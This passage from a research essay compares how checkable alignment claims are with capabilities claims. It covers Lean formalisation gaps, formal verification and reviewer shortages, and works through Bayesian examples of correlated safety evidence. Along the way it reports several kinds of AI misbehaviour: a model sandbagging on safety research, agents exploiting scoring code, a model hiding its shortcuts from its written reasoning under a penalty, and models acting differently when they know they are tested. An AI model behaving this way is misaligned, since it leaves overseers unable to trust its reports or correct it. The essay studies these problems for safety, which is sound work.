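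Even when the statement is right, Lean may have checked a different argument from the one in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues wrote a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof instead.

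Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. For example, one lemma in the paper uses bounds on m + 4 derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5 and is therefore weaker. They accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. But they argue that the Lean proof does not show that each step of the written one is correct. A mathematician who cites the lemma from the paper would be relying on a result that Lean did not check.

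"Checked in Lean" may also apply to only some of the claims in a release. On 4 December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, for which one counterexample was enough. The Lean proof covers one counterexample, but the six accompanying papers claim more, including that there are infinitely many, as GeekRadar pointed out in *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

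Using more AI systems to compare claims with artefacts may not solve the problem, because two systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree with each other. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, relying mainly on AI systems to check that the translations kept the original meaning. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who examined one of the books. Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the book's target statements, but he could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error.

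Bastounis and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a definition like the one of n picks out anything, even if it is given the answer to every halting problem. A checker can still require the author to prove that the object exists, and reject the definition if she can't. As with programs that halt, the checker will reject some good definitions but stay sound.

Eigner and colleagues recommend fixing the list of claims before running any tool, and translating each artefact literally back into words. A checker can also change one assumption at a time and rerun the check. If the proof still passes without an assumption that should matter, the artefact probably doesn't use it. Eigner and colleagues have tried only part of their procedure, on two short claims, so nobody knows how many mismatches it would catch.

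### Proofs about software

Programmers usually test a program on some inputs and hope it behaves similarly on the others. In formal verification, they instead prove that the program has a stated property on every input. Suppose a program stores 100 numbers in positions 0 to 99, and a loop reads positions 0 to 100. A test may miss the extra read, because position 100 often holds harmless data. An attempt to prove that every read stays between 0 and 99 will fail, and the place where it fails points to the bug.

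Rice's theorem, which Leike cited as an obstacle to reviewing code, does not stop a programmer from supplying a proof about her own program that a small checker can confirm.

Writing these proofs used to take a great deal of expert work. Experts spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's announcement, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, says Claude first had to fix bugs it found in some of the libraries.

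The two projects proved different kinds of things, so comparing 123 libraries with one kernel doesn't measure the speed-up. The seL4 team proved that the kernel's code does everything its specification requires. Anthropic's proofs cover narrower properties. One of them shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error. It covers only programs that run one task at a time, and only inputs up to a fixed size.

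Memory safety also doesn't guarantee that a program does its job. An encryption function could be memory-safe and still return every message unencrypted. To rule this out, someone has to specify what the function should do, and a mistake in the specification has the same effect as a mistranslated theorem. A proof about source code also usually assumes that the compiler and the chip work correctly.

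Still, attackers often break into software through memory errors, and testing alone could never establish that no input up to this size causes one. Finding the proof took the producer a great deal of work, but anyone can now confirm it by running a program.

### What AI research can borrow

AI researchers can use these tools when a claim is about mathematics, as with the theorems about debate, or about an ordinary program. Lean would have rejected any proof of the false theorem in the first version of the prover-estimator paper, though the researchers would still have had to find a better definition of stability.

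Someone who speeds up a training routine could prove that the new code performs the same calculation as the old. An evaluation team could prove that its grading program follows the published scoring rules. The second kind of proof would have helped when agents exploited errors in the scoring code, but it would not help when the rules themselves reward the wrong thing.

The software around a model may be the most promising target for safety research. "This agent cannot write to files outside its folder" is an absence claim about the restricted environment, not the model. Since that environment is an ordinary program, a proof could cover anything the agent might try, however capable it is. The proof would not cover a hardware fault or a person the agent persuades to copy a file.

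Claims such as "this model does not deceive its users" remain out of reach, because they have no formal statement to prove.

### More results than readers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Roughly 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. Xena noted that AI-generated Lean code needs several tests before a reader can rely on it, and that often, as with this release, nobody had yet run them systematically. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that no one had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues considered normal for research at this level.

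The three withdrawn papers had no Lean code, and they were withdrawn because of a sign error, the kind of mistake that Lean catches. But this is weak evidence of how reliable the other papers are, because three errors scattered at random would have about a one in six chance of all falling in papers without Lean code.

Producing these results may have cost no more than having people read them. Leech and colleagues estimated, very roughly, that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. The model solved 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it attempted, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each success cost about $1,000 to $11,000. At the rate Chen and colleagues paid their researchers, having an expert read for two days would cost $2,400. The generation-verification gap for a human reader could therefore be small or even negative. It has shrunk because proofs have become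 so cheap to produce, while reading them is no harder than before.

Experts' time is a bigger constraint than money. Only a few people in the world may be able to judge a result in a narrow specialty, and they have their own research to do. The Yang–Mills committee spent about a month on one submission. When it released OpenAI's remaining material on 25 November, it marked every item as unassessed.

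AI research was already short of reviewers. Submissions to the NeurIPS main track rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (Zong and Zhang, 2026). At Leike's estimate of 12 hours per paper, the reviewing required rose from about 114,000 hours to 259,000. Some reviewers are handing the work to AI. Ma cites a finding that AI generated 21% of the reviews for one major AI conference. The preprint server arXiv responded to the many AI-written survey articles in computer science by requiring that they pass peer review elsewhere first.

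Zong and Zhang call the growing stock of unchecked claims "verification debt". They argue that researchers already do a lot of checking that nobody else benefits from. One reader works through a key lemma, another runs the code, and a third notices an unfair comparison, but their findings stay in private notes. In October 2026 they proposed a shared record in which each check refers to a specific claim in a specific version of a paper.

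Each entry would also state how deep the check went. The shallowest level is a note that a paper is relevant to a topic. Deeper levels include checking one step of a proof, running the supplied code, reproducing a result with the same data, and testing it with new data. This would stop fifty people who skimmed a paper from outweighing one who audited it. Contributors would record their judgement before seeing anyone else's, so that early opinions don't sway later ones.

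The system would also suggest what to check next and who should check it. It would give higher scores to claims that are uncertain, important and neglected, and to checkers who have the right expertise and no ties to the authors, then divide the score by the resources the check is expected to need. An unread theorem that dozens of papers rely on would come before a tenth opinion on a famous result.

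Zong and Zhang have only proposed this system and have not yet tested whether their ranking identifies the most useful checks. A shared record could save a hundred readers from repeating the same work, but the first careful check of each claim would still take as long as it does now. The record would also attract producers who want their work to look well checked. Zong and Zhang would therefore verify every contributor's identity privately and give less weight to checks by people who share a laboratory, a model or code with the authors.

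## Alignment claims and capabilities claims compared

More expert readers would help both capabilities research and alignment research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that alignment research would still be harder to check. Their argument applies even if no AI system sabotages the research.

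One alignment claim is an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely a company's next AI system is to be scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is low enough, the company deploys the system. Such estimates are calibrated if, for example, one in 100 systems given a 1% estimate is scheming. Weather forecasters can check their calibration by counting, because they make thousands of forecasts and see the weather the next day. A company will assess only a few systems, and it may not find out for a long time whether any of them was scheming.

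### What researchers measure instead

Bowkis and colleagues call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria of success and competent experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as telling whether a photograph contains a bus, which almost anyone can do even though the rule is hard to state. The argument concerns fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. In the nineteenth century, for example, physicists widely believed that light travels through a medium called the aether, despite a lack of evidence for it.

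Deciding what a proxy implies is a fuzzy task for alignment researchers. A capabilities researcher who wants a model to write better programs can train it, count how many of its programs work, change the training and repeat. An alignment researcher can't put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Instead, she tests its honesty in artificial situations, looks for signs of deception in its internal activity, or tries her method on a weaker model. She then has to judge how much the result implies about the model she cares about, and she can get this wrong even if all her measurements are accurate.

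Scientists in other fields also make errors of judgement, but later work usually exposes them. Physicists gave up the aether after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905, and the delay did little harm. If a company wrongly concludes that a very capable system is safe, it may discover the mistake only after the system has done something irreversible. This part of the argument is about future systems, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because often the models' intentions appear in their written reasoning or their behaviour is obviously deceptive.

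### Ten studies with one assumption

A safety assessment usually combines many studies, and someone has to judge how strong the combined evidence is. Suppose a checker initially thinks a model is as likely to be scheming as not. She then reads ten studies, all reassuring. Each had an 80% chance of being reassuring if the model isn't scheming and a 40% chance if it is, so each study halves the odds of scheming. If the studies are independent, the odds fall from 1:1 to 1:1,024, which is a probability of about 0.1%.

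Now suppose that all ten studies assume the model behaves in tests as it does in use. If this is false, a scheming model passes as often as a harmless one and the studies reveal nothing. With a 10% chance that the assumption is false, a scheming model is about a tenth as likely as a harmless one to produce ten reassuring results:

0.9 × (1/1,024) + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101

The probability of scheming is then 0.101/1.101, or about 9.2%, more than 90 times the estimate for independent studies.

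| Evidence, all of it reassuring | Probability of scheming |
|---|---|
| Ten independent studies | 0.1% |
| Ten studies that share the assumption | 9.2% |
| A hundred studies that share the assumption | 9.1% |
| Ten studies that share it and one that doesn't need it | 4.8% |

Ninety more studies of the same kind would barely change the 9.2% chance that the model is scheming, but a single study that doesn't need the assumption would almost halve it. The 9.2% may be too low, because a scheming model has a reason to behave differently in tests. If the assumption fails half the time when a model is scheming, the chance after the ten studies is 33%.

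Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on the same theory of why models behave as they do. They point out that studies can also share errors because the AI agents that produced them share training data, or because the human reviewers have the same biases. Groups of papers can depend on one another even if no two of them are correlated, so comparing papers in pairs isn't enough. Engineers who write safety cases have proposed diagrams that record which pieces of evidence depend on which, but they can only record the dependences they have thought of. Debate protocols don't solve this either, because they split a conclusion into smaller claims, and the difficulty here is in combining uncertain claims into a conclusion.

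Capabilities research has the same problem. Ten benchmark results may all depend on the assumption that the questions didn't leak into the model's training data. But customers will soon notice if a supposedly excellent programming model writes bad programs, whereas the users of a scheming model might notice nothing until it has a chance to act.

### What training for approval does to errors

The experiments with coding agents showed that training against an imperfect check favours whatever passes it. Bowkis and colleagues apply this to human approval. When people reward research that looks right to them, the remaining errors are increasingly ones they don't notice.

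Suppose a body of work contains 100 errors. Ninety are ordinary, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and ten are subtle, which they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers therefore catch 82 of the 100. If training removes exactly the errors they catch, 18 remain, nine of each kind, and reviewers catch only half of those. After another round of training, about nine errors remain, almost all subtle, and reviewers catch 18% of them.

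The number of errors in the work has fallen from 100 to nine. But the reviewers now find only one or two of the nine, and if they think they still catch 82% of errors, they will conclude that there are about two in total.

AI agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", a file name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer who reads only the results would miss this mistake.

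This argument applies whenever people train AI systems to do research by rewarding work they approve of, including capabilities research. But capabilities researchers can more often avoid the problem by rewarding a measured outcome instead.

### Experiments, proofs and neither

Carlsmith is more optimistic because he thinks much of alignment research is ordinary science. He sorts research by the tools available for evaluating it. "Number-go-up" tasks are at one extreme, because people can evaluate them with a single measurement. Most of science requires more judgement, but researchers can check that judgement with experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof, and he thinks people have a fairly strong record of evaluating this kind of work. In what he calls conceptual research, they have neither experiments nor formal methods and can only think and argue.

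Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because other physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions. Philosophy and forecasts about the distant future usually do count, and people disagree about them for a very long time.

Alignment and capabilities research both include ordinary science and tasks that aim to improve a metric. A researcher can reduce a model's measured rate of sycophancy much as she would raise its math score. Alignment research has a larger conceptual part than capabilities research, which includes working out how future systems might go wrong and combining the evidence into a safety case. Some of this conceptual work becomes testable as models improve. Debate, for example, was only a theoretical proposal in 2018, and researchers have since run experiments on it.

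Carlsmith therefore agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that someone has to combine the evidence by judgement. They disagree more about how much this limits the rest of the research. Carlsmith notes that safety cases for aircraft and nuclear power also need such judgement. He is cautiously optimistic that researchers can rely mostly on experiments to build AI systems that are as good as the best human alignment researchers and safe to use. Those systems could then help with the conceptual part of the research.

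One commenter on Carlsmith's essay replied that ordinary science depends on conceptual work too. The commenter had found two figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical signals, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating either experiment would give the same number again. The commenter's explanation was that one experiment had instead measured how long the chemical takes to leave the gap between cells. Carlsmith answered that coming up with this explanation takes conceptual thinking, but that once someone has proposed it, others can test it.

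The commenter then pointed out a limit to that answer. A reader can usually check an AI system's report that a paper is missing a particular idea, but not a report that nothing is missing. Claims of absence are hard to check in every science.

Another commenter argued that capabilities research has an advantage that no effort can remove. Companies can ultimately judge capabilities by revenue, and later perhaps by the world's output of chips and electricity, while assessing alignment depends on fallible human judgement. Companies can also recover from a failed capabilities project. Carlsmith largely agreed, and thought it very possible that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate.

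Revenue shows whether a company's products are useful, but it is a slow and crude check on any particular research claim. It can't show which of 50 changes to a model's training helped, and it may rise because users enjoy being flattered by the model. It matters to this comparison mainly because a company whose capabilities research is badly mistaken will eventually see the effect on its revenue.

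### Capabilities claims without a good measure

The strongest objection to this comparison is that it usually sets the easiest capabilities claims against the hardest alignment claims. Many alignment failures can be measured. The agents that worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour had several benchmarks for each, with scores as quick to read as programming scores. Many important capabilities claims also lack an agreed measure.

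METR's time horizon is one of the best-known measures of AI progress. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses the estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours at the time. METR had few tasks that long, and for many of them it had to guess how long a person would take. The choice of statistical method also matters more as models approach the limit of what the test can measure. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing one modelling mistake had lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

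It is also unclear what a doubling of the time horizon means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more generally that every measure of capability measures only something related to it. A higher score may show that one model is better than another without showing how much better.

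In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Even so, the best recent models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. These are expert opinions about fuzzy work, much like a reviewer's opinion of a safety case. One of METR's researchers expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

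Even a claim that one model is better than another can be hard to check. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. But when Hong had both models do tasks from Epoch's own work, Fable scored 82% and Astra scored 65%. That same month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranked Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. All three results may be right about their own tasks, but a buyer choosing between the models still has to decide which tasks resemble hers.

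The small size of Epoch's test adds to the uncertainty. An earlier round had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the difference between two models typically varies by 25 points from task to task, the average over 11 tasks has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so a true difference of a few points could sometimes look like 17. The benchmarks also have problems. In October, Epoch reviewed eight, graded one as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four.

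*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives reasons why benchmark scores differ from performance on real work. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train models specifically to do well on benchmarks. Both reasons apply equally to benchmarks for deception.

Claims about the pace of AI progress are harder still to check. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The speed-up could therefore be modest, or large enough to fit a year's progress into about four months.

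*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Alignment research and capabilities research each include both kinds of task, and the kind of task is a better predictor of how hard a claim is to check than the branch of research is.

The case for parity between alignment and capabilities claims has one important gap. A company can make a lot of progress and money by improving only the capabilities it can measure. A model that is excellent at programming but mediocre at choosing research questions is still valuable. But a safety assessment that covers only measurable failures can't rule out others, and one of those could be enough to cause a disaster.

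### "Can do X" and "cannot do X"

An evaluator can check that a model is able to break into a particular server by having it try and confirming that it got in. Checking that it can't is harder, because it might succeed with other prompts, better tools, more attempts or further training. The model may also be holding back, as GPT-6 Astra did on some safety research.

Both claims are about capabilities, so the difference comes entirely from their form. The first is an existence claim and the second is an absence claim. The same difference appears within alignment, where a researcher who looks for failures makes claims that are about as easy to check as any in AI research.

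However, much of the apparent difference between the two fields comes from how often each needs each form of claim. To sell a model, a developer mostly needs to show what it can do, whereas showing that it is safe mostly means showing what it will not do. Some of these safety claims, such as "this model cannot help a beginner make a biological weapon", are about the model's capabilities.

### "Lowers loss" and "lowers deception"

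Developers train language models to reduce their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. For each word in the text, the loss depends on the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next:

loss = average of −log₂(probability of the actual next word)

If a model gives the right word a probability of one in eight each time, its loss is 3 bits per word. If the probability improves to one in four, the loss falls to 2 bits. To check whether a new training method lowers loss, someone compares models trained with and without it on text that none of them has seen. This can be expensive, but it requires no interpretation.

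A researcher checking whether a method reduces deception needs the same training runs as one checking a capabilities claim. She also has to choose situations in which a model might deceive, decide which replies are misleading, and work out whether the model was lying or mistaken. Then she has to judge whether the situations resemble real use.

A claim that a method lowers loss and a claim that it reduces deception both compare two averages, so their logical form doesn't explain why the first is easier to check. But loss is a number with an exact definition, while deception is a property that a score can only measure indirectly. A fairer comparison would pair the claim about loss with a claim about scores on a deception test, or the claim about deception with a claim about a capability that is also measured indirectly.

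| What the claim is about | Capabilities | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| A score | This method lowers loss on this text. | This method lowers the share of these replies that this judge labels deceptive. |
| A property | This method makes the model a better researcher. | This method makes the model more honest. |

In both alignment and capabilities research, claims about scores are easy to check and claims about properties are hard to check. The two fields still differ in how directly a test supports a claim. Doing well on a held-out test of ability is direct evidence of the ability. For example, a model can't predict unseen text well without being good at predicting text. Good behaviour in a test is only indirect evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, because a model that recognises the test can behave honestly just for the test.

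Two results from 2026 show a score improving without a matching improvement in the property it was meant to measure. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to behave better in fictional dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the models' test scores but not their results on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on one such test to about zero, even though the training situations were very different from those in the test. A researcher who had looked only at the test scores could have chosen the training that didn't improve the audit results.

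This failure also occurs in capabilities research. Training a model on questions like those in a mathematics benchmark can raise its score without making it much better at mathematics. In both fields, the remedy is a held-out test, which Kutasov and colleagues used.

Google described a different kind of failure in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who measured shortcuts by reading the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement.

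Here the training made the measurement less reliable, because the proxy was the model's own account of what it was doing. Google could calculate the share of unmentioned shortcuts only because it had a way to recognise a shortcut without relying on that account. A checker can find a shortcut in a coding task by reading the code, but she may have only the model's account to go on when she is looking for a hidden goal that the model hasn't yet acted on. This difference does come from the field, since capabilities researchers rarely have to rely on a model's reports about itself.

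### "This trend continues" and "this method still works at ten times the size"

Alignment claims and capabilities claims are both predictions about systems that nobody has built. The direct way to check either is to build the next system and measure it. Until then, researchers can only measure smaller systems and extrapolate the trend.

For capabilities, the trend can be more reliable than the individual measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long METR's tasks take people. The time horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all models equally raises or lowers the whole curve without changing its slope.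 At the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues estimated, a factor of 2.3 equals only about four months of progress.

A reliable slope on METR's tasks doesn't guarantee a good prediction about other work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times too long. If both kinds of horizon doubled every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 would put the measured horizons about 18 months behind, but Naam found that the gap was growing.

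Waiting doesn't always settle such a forecast either. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, and in March she wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. In November Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, close to her January figure. But METR had added harder tasks in the meantime, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

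A researcher would check whether an alignment method still works on a model ten times as large by training that model with and without the method and auditing both versions. The methods that automated researchers found for ten kinds of misbehaviour still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, but in an earlier experiment, a method that had worked well on small models made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4. Researchers could also measure a method at several model sizes and extrapolate, as they do for capabilities.

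Extrapolating from small models to larger ones is riskier for alignment claims than for capabilities claims, because the measurement may fail at the same model size as the method. Loss is defined the same way for a model of any size, but an audit that works on a small model may stop working on a larger one that can recognise audits. People notice when a capabilities trend breaks because the next model performs worse than expected, but an audit may still show a good result after an alignment method has failed.

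This pair therefore has two sources of difficulty. The first is the form of the claim, which predicts an untested case, and that is hard in any field. The second is the subject, because a larger model may defeat the test. This second difficulty also affects some capabilities claims, such as "the next model will still be unable to do this", because a more capable model may be better at hiding what it can do.

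### Systems that surpass their evaluators

Bowkis and colleagues expect alignment research to become harder to check as AI systems improve. More capable agents will design more elaborate experiments, and their arguments may use concepts that people can't follow. They may also invent the measures that other agents then optimise, so a flaw in one measure would affect all the research that uses it. A more capable model could also misbehave in more ways, and checkers would have to test for all of them. If models learn to influence their own training, for example, every study that assumed they couldn't would fail at the same time.

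Many capabilities results will remain checkable even when nobody understands them. A person who can't follow how an AI system designed a faster program can still time the program. If alignment claims depend on human understanding and capabilities claims don't, alignment claims will become harder to check relative to capabilities claims as research becomes harder to understand.

Carlsmith gives several reasons why it may not. People first need to evaluate research at the level of the best human experts, which is much easier than evaluating the work of a superintelligence. Automated researchers at that level could then run many experiments on better ways to evaluate more advanced work. When people can no longer judge the research itself, they can still study the system that produced it, for instance by examining its internal activity or testing how its behaviour carries over from work they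 can judge to work they can't.

He also expects companies to put a lot of effort into evaluating fuzzy work, because they want AI systems to develop business strategies and search for cures for cancer. Where they fail, capabilities research will slow down too. But he thinks a mistake in alignment research may do more harm than a bad business strategy, and that the solutions may arrive too late if AI systems are already speeding up capabilities research.

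Bowkis and colleagues answer that nobody can directly measure how well an AI system's good work carries over to tasks that people can't evaluate, so researchers would need either a theory that predicts it or a better way of judging those tasks. They propose experiments in which people without specialist knowledge, helped by AI systems, judge work that experts can mark. By widening the gap in knowledge between the judges and the systems, researchers could see whether the judges' error rate rises faster for safety claims than for capabilities claims. The experiments would still need experts to mark the answers, so they couldn't measure this for tasks beyond human expertise.
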